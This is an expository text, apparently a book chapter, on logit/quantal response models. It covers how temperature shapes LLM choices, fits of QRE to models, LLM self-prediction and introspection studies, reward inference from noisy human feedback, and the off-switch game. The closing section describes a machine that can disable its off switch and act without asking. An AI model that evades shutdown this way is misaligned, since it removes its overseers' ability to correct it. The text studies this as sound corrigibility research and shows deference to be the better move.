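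A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model then draws a token with probability

P(token) = exp(z/T) / Σ exp(z/T)

and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next position. T is the sampling temperature. If the label "A" scores 2 more than "B" and no other token has a realistic chance, the model answers A 88% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2.

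Operators often cut off unlikely tokens as well. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) lists the usual methods, including top-k sampling (keep the k most probable tokens) and top-p sampling (keep the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p). With p = 0.95, a model that gives one action's label a probability of 96% always picks that action, whereas the logit rule gives every action some chance.

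If the model reasons in writing before it answers, much of the randomness in its choice comes from the reasoning. The probability of an action is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the operator has to estimate it from repeated runs.

Describing the same decision in different words also changes the scores. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts describing events with fixed odds, such as a coin toss. The probabilities of the models' answers did not match those odds and shifted with the words used, their order and how common they were.

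### Why sampling temperature is not λ

The sampling formula has the same form as the logit rule, with 1/T in place of λ, but it uses token scores instead of payoffs. The two rules give the same probabilities only if score differences are proportional to payoff differences. If scores rise by c, a number nobody sets, for each unit of payoff, then λ = c/T.

Suppose a model identifies the better of two options and gives its label a logit 3 higher than the other's, however large the payoff difference is. At T = 1, it picks the better option 95% of the time. A researcher would estimate a λ of 30 if the payoffs differ by 0.1 and a λ of 0.3 if they differ by 10, although the temperature is the same. If the model also favours whichever option comes first, it will choose the first of two equally good options more than half the time, which no value of λ can reproduce.

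Low temperature also differs from high precision. At temperatures near zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, whereas an agent with infinite λ gives the best answer every time. If the model's most probable line of reasoning contains an error, the model makes that error more consistently as the temperature falls.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 play a bluffing game against itself at different temperatures. Each player privately gets a number from 1 to 6 and claims that number or a higher one, and the other player may challenge the claim. When its number was 3 or less, the model bluffed 57% of the time at a temperature of 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1.

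Ten games at each temperature are too few to show how temperature affects choices. The 55% bluffing rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so if temperature only rescaled the log odds of bluffing, the rate at T = 0.3 could be anywhere from 36% to 89%.

### Fitting quantal response models to language models

*Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) fitted truncated quantal response equilibrium (QRE) to 22 language models. The models played 13 games 30 times each, at a temperature of 1. In truncated QRE, players take τ steps of reasoning on average, and a player who takes k steps has a precision of γk. The paper estimated τ and γ separately for each game and compared the models by τ. The table shows four of the models in the basic version of four kinds of game.

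| Model | Competitive | Cooperative | Mixed-motive | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 0.60 | 1.67 | 3.59 |
| GPT-o1 | 4.74 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 3.98 |
| GPT-o3-mini | 1.31 | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 3.55 | 2.72 | 3.08 |

No model has a stable τ. GPT-o1 has the highest estimate in the competitive game but one close to zero in the mixed-motive game. In the competitive game, asking models to reason step by step raised the estimate for Claude 3 Opus from 1.13 to 4.26 but lowered the one for GPT-4o from 1.54 to 0.51. Some estimates also changed when the prompt gave the model a persona. For example, GPT-4o's τ was higher with female personas than with male ones.

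Part of this variation may come from the method. In a two-action game where both players have the same payoffs, the data amount to a single frequency, which cannot determine both τ and γ. For example, if defecting in a prisoner's dilemma always gains 1 and a model defects in 27 of 30 runs, a τ of 1.6 with a very large γ fits exactly, and so does a τ of 3.1 with a γ of 1. The estimates also seem to have a ceiling, since six models share a value of exactly 4.225 in one game.

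Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated λ in the bluffing game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The table gives their results for the bluffing game at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Estimated λ | Bluffs with a number of 3 or less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 73% |

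In the payoff formula that Pechon-Elkins and Chun used, a player receives the number she claims. The real game did not work this way, so λ here describes sensitivity to payoffs that the models never faced, and these numbers do not measure how well the models played. Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose this and treat λ only as a summary of the fit. They also found that a constant bluff rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as QRE did.

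In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimate was zero for all six models with usable data, even though they cooperated in 85% to 99.5% of rounds. The payoff formula ranks defection higher in almost every round, so the closest the logit rule can come to those cooperation rates is 50%. An estimate of zero can therefore come from choices that are far from random but follow something other than the assumed payoffs.

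The first version of the paper reported a λ of 1.10 for a seventh model, Kimi K2, in the same game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later found that 78% of Kimi K2's answers were empty because its hidden reasoning had used up the token limit. Their program had recorded every empty answer as a defection.

Claude Haiku bluffed 58% or 59% of the time under each of the three descriptions of the bluffing game that were tested. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, 67% under a formal one and 65% under a minimal one. The cause is unclear, because the formal and minimal descriptions both omitted the word "bluff" and displayed the range of allowed claims more prominently.

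The largest data set comes from *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026). It contains 201,600 choices from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5, in twelve two-action games similar to lopsided matching pennies. People had already played these games in an experiment by Selten and Chmura. Zhao and colleagues fitted a separate λ to each pairing of players in each game and measured how far the predicted frequencies were from the observed ones.

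The average misfit was 0.243 when models played models and 0.009 when people played people. QRE therefore gives a typical pair of the models' actions about 78% of the probability it should have, compared with 99% for the human data. With 200 pairs of choices for each pairing of models, chance variation would add less than 0.01 to the misfit.

People had an advantage in this comparison because they played 200 rounds and could learn from them, while each model made isolated choices without feedback. QRE may therefore fit models better once they have some experience of the game.

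Zhao and colleagues also propose a more flexible equilibrium in which the players' choices can depend on each other. It reduced the misfit between models only to 0.235, which is not surprising because the models could not communicate and saw no common signal.

Very consistent play may explain some of the misfit. In a separate game with three actions per player, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini chose the Nash equilibrium actions 98% to 99% of the time, which QRE can match with a high λ. But in matching pennies, for any pair of actions, one player would do better by switching. So if each player almost always repeats one action, one of them is nearly always choosing the worse action, which QRE rules out.

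### Predicting one's own answers

A researcher who fits λ looks at a model's choices from outside. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked whether a model can predict its choices better than an outsider can. They gave models hypothetical questions about short answers. For example, a model might have to say what the second character of its answer would be if someone asked it to continue a list of animals. It had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The experiment had four steps:

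1. They recorded a model's real answers to many prompts.
2. They trained the model on about 30,000 examples to predict properties of those answers.
3. They trained a second model on the same examples, so that it learned to predict the first model.
4. They tested both on kinds of prompts that the training had not included.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o is the stronger model, so it should have predicted Llama's answers better if the examples contained everything worth knowing about Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted them with 36.6%. When one model was predicting the other, its accuracy stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

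Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no further questions about the model itself. Where its answers changed, its predictions matched the new ones 35% of the time and the old ones 22%. The researchers suggest that the model internally computes what it would answer and then works out the property it was asked about.

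The models' ability to predict their own behavior was narrow. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly only 32.6% of the time, barely better than always guessing its most common answer. Even trained models could not predict the length of a text they would write or the name of a story's main character. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were right 76.5% of the time.

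### Guessing the sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini models about their own sampling temperature, which a model does not receive as an input. When they asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually replied that it had none. In another prompt, they asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from it whether the temperature was high or low. They present cases in which the model answered correctly, but they did not set out to measure how often it would.

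Comșa and Shanahan count a model's correct report of its temperature as a minimal form of introspection. They require only that an internal state cause an accurate report of itself, and here the temperature influenced the sentence the model wrote, which in turn influenced the report.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that this definition is too broad. If someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, he can correctly report a fever without introspecting. They propose that introspection must be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

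They repeated the task with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each prompt three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was.

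In a second study, Song and colleagues showed each model sentences written by itself and by the other models, with a description of the prompt. Models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and no better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) likewise concludes that the reports depend on features of the text that any reader could use.

The low accuracy is partly a result of the experiment's design. The prompts varied sentence style independently of temperature, so a model that judges temperature by style will do badly. Style might be a better guide with neutral prompts, but an outside observer could use it too, so the comparison between models is better evidence against introspection than the low accuracy is.

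In principle, a model could still have an advantage over an outsider. Suppose that each of 20 steps offers two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1. The less likely token should then appear in the sentence about 0.2 times on average at T = 0.5 and five times at T = 2. A model that could compare the sentence with its own scores would detect this difference more easily than an outsider with different scores. Song and colleagues found no sign that the four models made this comparison.

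### Predicting a distribution

A model can correctly predict its most likely answer without being able to predict how often it gives other answers. Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a model that answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its answer is therefore "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. If the model always predicts "a", it is right 70% of the time. If it instead predicts "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, it is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, even though its predictions now show the whole distribution of the second character.

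*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the same point about confidence in factual answers. A model that is 70% sure of an answer should state a confidence of 70%, but it should give that answer every time to be right as often as possible. How often a model gives an answer therefore measures its confidence only if the task rewards matching the two.

An agent that plans around its own mistakes needs to know the probability of each action it might take. If it predicts only its most likely action, it will overvalue a later choice between payoffs of 1 and 0, as the naive agent did.

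Binder and colleagues tested distributions by running 1,000 prompts 20 times each at a temperature of 1. They compared how often a model gave each answer with how often it predicted that answer. For the second character of an animal's name, the average gap was:

| Predictor | Average gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model before training | 23.0 |
| Another model trained on its answers | 21.3 |
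| The model trained on its own answers | 8.7 |

The training examples contained only the model's answers at temperature 0, with no information about how often it would give others. The improvement therefore suggests that the model drew on its own probabilities. The gain was smaller for some other properties. Binder and colleagues counted the model's predictions, which varied from run to run, rather than asking it to state a percentage.

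An error of 8.7 points can still matter. If an agent choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0 picks the higher one 73% of the time but expects to do so 82% of the time, its perceived precision λ̂ is 1.5, while its actual precision is 1. It would then turn down a sure payoff of 0.8 for this choice, which is worth 0.73 on average. If it overestimated by 23 points, λ̂ would be 3.2.

A model may also fail to act on probabilities that it can state. If a game calls for playing Left 20% of the time, the model has to produce that frequency across separate runs, and the results of Lovering and colleagues suggest that it often won't. Training can help. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes training 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions. The models became much better at matching the requested probabilities, including for types of distribution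 not in the training data.

Any forecast of a model's choices also has to specify the prompt. GPT-4o-mini bluffs 8% of the time under one description of the bluffing game and nearly 60 percentage points more often under another.

An artificial agent that can run copies of itself from the same text can estimate its choice probabilities without introspection, by counting how often the copies make each choice. With 100 runs, the standard error of each estimated frequency is at most 5 percentage points. This method captures the combined effects of temperature, wording and written reasoning, but it requires 100 runs to forecast a single decision.

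## Inferring what people want from noisy choices

Reward inference applies the logit rule in reverse, using what a person did to estimate how much each option is worth to her. Machine-learning researchers use it when they cannot write down what a system should aim for but can collect people's choices, comparisons or demonstrations. When the data are demonstrations of a task with several steps, they call it inverse reinforcement learning.

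Suppose an assistant has to find out whether someone prefers tea or coffee. It considers two possible rewards: either tea is worth 1 more to her, or coffee is. It gives each a prior probability of one half. She then picks tea. If the assistant assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational with a precision of 1, the likelihood of this choice is 73% if she prefers tea and 27% if she prefers coffee. Bayes' rule turns the prior P(r) and the likelihood of her choice c into a posterior:

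P(r | c) = P(c | r, λ̂) P(r) / Σ_r′ P(c | r′, λ̂) P(r′)

The assistant now puts the probability that she prefers tea at 73%. If she picks tea three times in a row, the odds rise to e³, or about 20 to 1.

The assistant cannot infer her precision from her choices alone, so it has to assume a value, λ̂, which determines how much evidence each choice provides. At λ̂ = 5, seeing her choose tea once makes the assistant 99% sure that she prefers it, while at λ̂ = 0 it learns nothing from her choices.

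### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Researchers had developed separate methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, spoken instructions and pushes on a robot's arm. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula covers most of them. The observer specifies a choice set, which lists everything the person could have done, and a grounding, which translates each option into robot behaviour. The observer then assumes that the person chooses by the logit rule, where each option's payoff is the expected reward of the corresponding behaviour.

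When a person compares two trajectories (sequences of states and actions), the choice set is those two trajectories. When she gives a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory she could have shown. When she tells the robot not to go over the water, it is every instruction she could have given, and each instruction stands for a trajectory picked at random from those that obey it.

Jeon and colleagues justify the logit rule as the least committal assumption about how someone chooses. Suppose an observer knows only that a person's average payoff is ε below that of the best option. Many sets of choice probabilities fit this, and the least committal is the most evenly spread, which maximises the entropy −Σ p log p while keeping the average payoff Σ p u fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives log p = λu plus a constant, which is the logit rule. For options worth 1 and 0, an ε of 0.27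 gives a λ of 1.

An observer can use this argument to choose an assumption when nothing else is known, but it does not show that people err this way. It also gives no reason to keep λ constant. Someone who loses 0.27 on average when choosing between 10 and 0 has a λ of only 0.36.

### Three models with one name

In a task with several steps, the observer must also make an assumption about how the person predicts her own later choices. The naive, sophisticated and soft values of a later choice all appear in the literature, often under the same name, Boltzmann rationality.

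*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines a Boltzmann-rational person as one who applies the logit rule to the value each action would have if perfect play followed, which makes her naive. It treats the soft-value model separately, under the name maximal causal entropy. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) averages over the person's own later noise, which makes her sophisticated. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) uses soft values for demonstrations.

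Jeon and colleagues include two of the models in one paper. In their main formula, the person picks a whole trajectory at once, which is equivalent to using soft values if each action has only one possible outcome. A footnote gives a version for single actions in which the person is naive.

The difference matters in the earlier example, where a person with a precision of 1 can take a sure 0.8 or choose later between 1 and 0. Suppose she is sophisticated, so she takes the sure amount 52% of the time. An observer knows this frequency, her precision and every payoff except that of the better later option, which is really 1.

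| Assumed model | Predicted frequency of taking the sure 0.8 | Inferred value of the better later option |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 45% | 0.73 |
| Sophisticated | 52% | 1 |
| Soft value | 37% | 0.07 |

All three observers agree that the later choice as a whole is worth 0.73 to her. In the naive model, all of this value comes from the better option. In the soft-value model, log 2 (about 0.69) of it comes from having two options, which leaves very little for the better one.

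An assistant that makes no errors could keep the later choice for her and then pick the 1. But if it relies on the naive or the soft-value model, it will estimate that the best she can get later is worth less than 0.8 and take the sure amount, copying a precaution she needs only because of her own mistakes.

Also observing the later choices reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If the observer fits one value to both stages by maximum likelihood, the estimate rises to 0.81 under the naive model and 0.57 under the soft-value model. The two stages imply different values, which could alert the observer that the model is wrong.

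### Assuming the wrong bias

Chan and colleagues tested what happens when a person has a systematic bias and the observer assumes ordinary noise. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Each simulated person planned with one bias, such as looking only a few steps ahead, overestimating the chance of good outcomes, or caring only about the best moment of an experience.

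The people acted in 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. After watching 3, 15 or 30 steps, the observer used exact Bayesian updating to assign probabilities to 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. Guessing uniformly scores log 64, or 4.16.

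An observer that assumed Boltzmann rationality with λ̂ = 10 did much worse than one with the correct model, and sometimes worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer assumes that she considered both, and concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her as the distant one.

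In many cases, the observer did better just by knowing the type of bias, even if its estimate of the bias's strength was wrong. Mistaking one kind of short-sightedness for the other also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

When the observer used the correct model, some biased people revealed more about their rewards than perfectly rational people did. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, the observer's log loss was 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead and 1.38 for those who planned seven. A uniform guess scores 1.39, so the far-sighted drivers revealed almost nothing. They merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed, while the short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared about it enough.

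Logit noise can be informative for a similar reason. A perfect maximiser behaves the same way whether an option is better by 0.1 or by 5, but a Boltzmann-rational person errs less often when the difference is larger. An observer who models her errors correctly can therefore use them to infer how strongly she prefers one option over another.

### Why overestimating precision is worse

Chan and colleagues fixed λ̂ at 10 in their experiment, so part of the harm may have come from overconfidence. For example, suppose the tea drinker's true precision is 1 and the assistant sees one of her choices. The table gives the assistant's average log loss for different values of λ̂.

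| Assumed precision (λ̂) | Probability given to the drink she picked being her favourite | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.66 |
| 5 | 99% | 1.35 |

Halving λ̂ increases the loss by 0.03, and doubling it increases the loss by 0.08. Above about 2.2, the assistant would do better to ignore her choice. The loss never exceeds that of learning nothing when λ̂ is too low, but it grows without limit as λ̂ rises, because she picks the wrong drink 27% of the time and the assistant then becomes ever more certain of the wrong answer. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a choice that falls short of the best by d, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−λ̂d).

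One experiment compared three observers in simulated grid worlds. One assumed λ was 1, one knew the true λ, and one estimated it. To estimate λ, the third observer gave the person four known rewards to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback on each. All three observers then inferred an unknown reward from five pieces of feedback. When people were very noisy, the observer that estimated λ did almost as well as the one that knew it, and much better than the one that assumed it was 1.

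In the next experiments, the simulated people had biases that the observers did not model. Estimating λ̂ still helped when people were short-sighted or cared only about the best moment, though an observer that knew the bias often did much better. It did not help when people were optimistic. The best λ̂ for an optimistic person varied with the reward, so a value estimated from the calibration tasks did not work for other rewards.

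A close fit did not guarantee an accurate inference either. For extremely short-sighted people, the logit model with a fitted λ̂ could closely reproduce the behaviour with almost any reward.

A study with seven volunteers agreed with the simulations. The volunteers did a difficult task, demonstrating routes through a grid with slippery controls, and an easy one, comparing pairs of routes. Fitting λ̂ improved inference from the demonstrations but made no difference to inference from the comparisons, which people made almost perfectly.

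Underestimating λ can also cause problems when the observer chooses what to ask. In one simulation, people's λ was 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. An observer that assumed 1 for both underrated the comparisons and asked for too many demonstrations. The usual advice to err on the low side therefore applies more to interpreting feedback than to choosing which feedback to collect.

### Errors that repeat

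The logit rule treats every choice as an independent draw, but many mistakes are habits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who walks to work by route A for four days although route B is shorter. An observer who knows her reward and assumes Boltzmann rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day, because under that model past errors don't help predict future ones.

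If the reward is unknown, the same assumption makes the observer overconfident. Suppose one route is worth 1 more to her than the other and λ̂ is 1. An observer who treats the four days as separate choices will put the odds that she prefers route A at e⁴, or about 55 to 1. If she chose once and then followed a habit, the four days contain only one choice, and the odds should be about 2.7 to 1. More days of data would make the observer more overconfident.

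Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the logit rule to whole policies. A person chooses a policy with probability proportional to exp(λJ), where J is its expected total reward, and then sticks to it. The observer updates beliefs about her policy after each action, and so soon expects her to take route A.

They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare soup together. The observer knew the reward and had to predict each player's next action. In all three kitchens, ordinary Boltzmann rationality predicted no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of other players, although it adapted to each person within a single game of under three minutes.

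Laidlaw and Dragan did not test reward inference, but they argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known will not infer the right reward from behaviour either. This is plausible but too strong as a general rule, since a model can predict poorly how often people err and still identify the option they favour.

### What the theory guarantees

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which wrong assumptions are harmless when the observer knows the person's choice probabilities in every state. Their first result covers an observer who assumes naive Boltzmann rationality and a person who takes every action sometimes. The observer finds a reward with the right optimal policies exactly when, in every state, the person chooses the best action more often than any other, whether or not she follows the logit rule. The best action is the one that would be best if she acted perfectly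 afterwards.

The sophisticated person in the 0.8 example fails this test. Keeping the later choice is best if she then picks the option worth 1, but she takes the sure amount 52% of the time because she expects that she will sometimes choose wrongly. A person with soft values can fail it too, since, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, such people may favour suboptimal actions. For example, at λ = 1 such a person would pass up a sure 0.8 about 60% of the time for a later choice between two options worth 0.5 each, because that choice has a soft value of 1.19.

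A stricter requirement is that the inferred reward should rank all policies correctly, not only identify the best. The Boltzmann model can meet this requirement when λ̂ is wrong, but not when it contains any other error. If a single λ applies to all of the person's choices, a wrong λ̂ multiplies every reward by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This does not contradict Ghosal and colleagues, whose observers had only a few pieces of feedback and a limited set of possible rewards.

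Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how large the errors can get. Their distance measure compares the directions of two rewards after removing differences that do not affect the ranking of policies, and runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. They proved that the distance can reach 0.5 if the observer is wrong, by however little, about how much the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to.

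This happens because very different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that entering a room brings a reward of 950 and leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 1,000. Someone who discounts each step by a factor of 0.95 is indifferent to a visit, because the discounted penalty is also 950. At a factor of 0.96, the discounted penalty is 960, so a visit leaves her 10 worse off. An observer who assumes the wrong factor can therefore misinterpret her indifference. But few people have rewards like this, and the theorem describes the worst case. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, if the true reward is still among them.

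They also proved that tiny differences in observed behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. At λ = 1, someone who prefers tea by 0.001 picks it 50.02% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by 0.001 picks tea 49.98% of the time. Their measure counts confusing the two as a total error, though the mistake would leave either person almost no worse off.

### Errors and preferences look alike

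All of these results assume that the person is trying to get what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot establish this. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. For any reward and any behaviour, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward.

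Under the logit rule, choice probabilities depend on the precision λ multiplied by the payoff difference. Someone with a precision of 1 who prefers tea therefore behaves exactly like someone with a precision of −1 who prefers coffee equally strongly but tends to choose the drink she likes less. Observing more choices cannot distinguish them. An observer who assumes that λ is positive rules out the second person without any evidence from the choices.

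Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the sensible explanation to the strange one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Reversing both adds only a few characters, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Some useless explanations are simpler than the sensible one. For example, the person may want nothing and follow a fixed list of actions, or her reward may be 1 for whatever she does.

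They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and cannot get them from the behaviour itself. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has acted against her own interests. Ghosal and colleagues supplied such an assumption directly when they told people which reward to pursue during calibration.

### Many annotators, one reward

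*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that when language model developers fit one reward to comparisons from many annotators, they can bias the result by ignoring differences between annotators, including how precise they are and what they want.

If people differ only in precision, an observer who pools their choices will underestimate large differences in quality. In the earlier mixture of people with precisions of 0 and 5, an observer who assumes λ̂ = 1 for everyone would infer differences of 0.47, 1.08 and 1.10 when the true differences are 0.2, 1 and 3. The observer would therefore rate a harmful answer as hardly worse than a mediocre one.

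Estimating a λ for each annotator addresses this, but the developer has to know who made each comparison. *MixDPO* (2026) compares two public datasets. Community Alignment has judgements from 3,196 people, while Anthropic HH relied on about 115 and does not record which of them made which judgement, so a developer cannot use it to estimate a λ for each annotator.

Many annotators provide few comparisons, so *PEBS* (2026) uses partial pooling, a standard statistical method that pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when there is less data on that person. It argues that a single reward can be accurate overall and still predict individual annotators poorly.

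A person's precision may also depend on the question. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward together with a precision that varies with context. It fixes one coefficient of the precision at 1 because the data determine only the product of reward and precision. When both are estimated, the likelihood may have more than one peak, so a search for the maximum can stop at the wrong one.

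When annotators want different things, pooling their choices can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A by 1 and 40% prefer answer B by 3, so that B is better by 0.6 on average. If everyone has a precision of 1, people choose A 46% of the time and the pooled reward correctly favours B. If everyone has a precision of 5, they choose A 60% of the time and the pooled reward favours A. More careful annotators make the estimate worse here because their choices no longer show that the minority cares more. Whether the average is the right target is an ethical question.

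*The Sign Estimator* (2025) aims to estimate the average reward and changes the loss function used to fit the pooled reward. With 200,000 training examples, this reduced the angle between the estimated and true average rewards from about 63 degrees to 41 (90 degrees would mean they were unrelated). Sorting people into two groups and fitting a reward to each also beat ordinary pooling, but three or five groups did worse than two.

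Duplicate answers can also change the reward fitted to a mixed population. With a single Boltzmann-rational person, paired comparisons avoid the red-bus/blue-bus problem, because a copy of one answer does not affect a choice between two others. But suppose that in a mixed population A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 68%. If every pair is equally common, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by the sum of their win rates, so A comes first with 1.15 against 1.13 for B. Adding a copy of C changes the totals to 1.75 for A and 1.81 for B, so B gets the higher reward.

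*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy of an existing option should leave the learned reward unchanged, and extends the requirement to near copies. This matters because language models can easily produce many similar answers to one prompt.

### Lowering λ̂ for suspect judgements

If an observer can tell which comparisons are likely to be mistaken, it can give them a lower λ̂. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* asks a language model how likely each judgement is to reflect a known cognitive bias. It then sets the precision for that comparison to

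λ̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where D is the estimated probability of bias, θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply λ̂ falls around it. What matters is whether the chosen answer shows the bias, not whether the question invites it. A judgement that avoids the trap therefore keeps its full weight.

The main test used about 29,000 questions on which people often show a bias. The labels were simulated, with three biased judgements for every correct one. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. Training with any fixed λ̂ lowered this to about 1.7%, while training with the adjusted λ̂ raised it to 67.6%.

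A fixed λ̂ could not have worked, because changing its value only rescales the reward. With three wrong labels for each right one, the fitted reward favours the correct answer only if the right label gets more than three times the precision of the wrong ones. The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each type of bias. Compared with a fixed λ̂, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognised with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four types where the judge was close to guessing.

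For each type of bias, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples to check whether the judge's scores pointed in the right direction, and reversed the scores if they didn't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge and these examples supply the normative assumptions. With real annotators, a language model's scores would determine whose stated preferences count for less, and there would be no simulated labels to check those scores against.

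### People who are still learning

A person's choices may also be poor because she is still learning what she likes. Someone new to a film service might watch a range of genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies an observer who sees such a person's choices but not how much she enjoys them.

If the observer assumes only that her average loss per choice approaches zero, it can learn to identify her best option by predicting that her last choice is her favourite. But it cannot in general learn how much the other options are worth. If she happens to start with her favourite and never switches, her loss is zero, but her choices don't show how the other options compare.

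The observer can learn more if the person choosing remains Boltzmann-rational while her reward estimates approach the truth. It then finds the rewards that would produce her choice frequencies so far, and its average error shrinks towards zero because she never stops choosing the worse options, so her choices keep providing information about them. The observer must know her λ, and some stronger guarantees are still conjectures.

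### When the model is good enough

The main practical reason to assume Boltzmann rationality is that it gives every observation a simple likelihood. If λ̂ is known and the reward is a weighted sum of features, every local maximum of the log-likelihood of a set of comparisons is also a global maximum, so standard methods can fit the model to very large datasets. The same formula also lets a developer combine several kinds of feedback. Boltzmann rationality also offers some protection against misspecification, whereas Skalse and Abate proved that a model of perfect choice tolerates none.

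How accurate the model has to be depends on what the observer wants to learn.

| What the observer wants to know | What has to be true of the person |
|---|---|
| Her best action in each observed situation | She chooses it more often than any other |
| How she ranks all policies | She follows the assumed logit model, with one λ throughout |
| How much better one option is than another | The same, and the observer knows λ |

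These conditions assume that the observer has plenty of data and is right about the person's options, how much she discounts the future and what her actions lead to. With little data, her errors must also be roughly independent, or the observer will become too confident. The first condition is fairly plausible for simple comparisons between answers that an annotator can judge, but much less plausible for long tasks, where people have habits, plan only a few steps ahead and make allowances for their own later mistakes.

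None of the three conditions guarantees that the inferred reward will still be right in a new environment. Someone who takes a bus that is early half the time and late the other half reveals how much she values that mixture, but not how much she minds being late. If the timetable changes, even an observer with a perfect model of her noise may not know whether she would still take the bus.

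## When a machine should defer to a noisy human

A machine that has estimated what someone wants still has to decide whether to act on the estimate or let her choose. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced this decision to a game with two players. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person, where doing nothing is worth 0. She knows U. The machine wants the best outcome for her but has only a probability distribution over U. It has three moves:

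- It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch first.
- It can switch itself off.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead or switches the machine off.

If she never errs, waiting is at least as good as the other two moves, because she blocks the action only when it would harm her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is almost sure the action is good.

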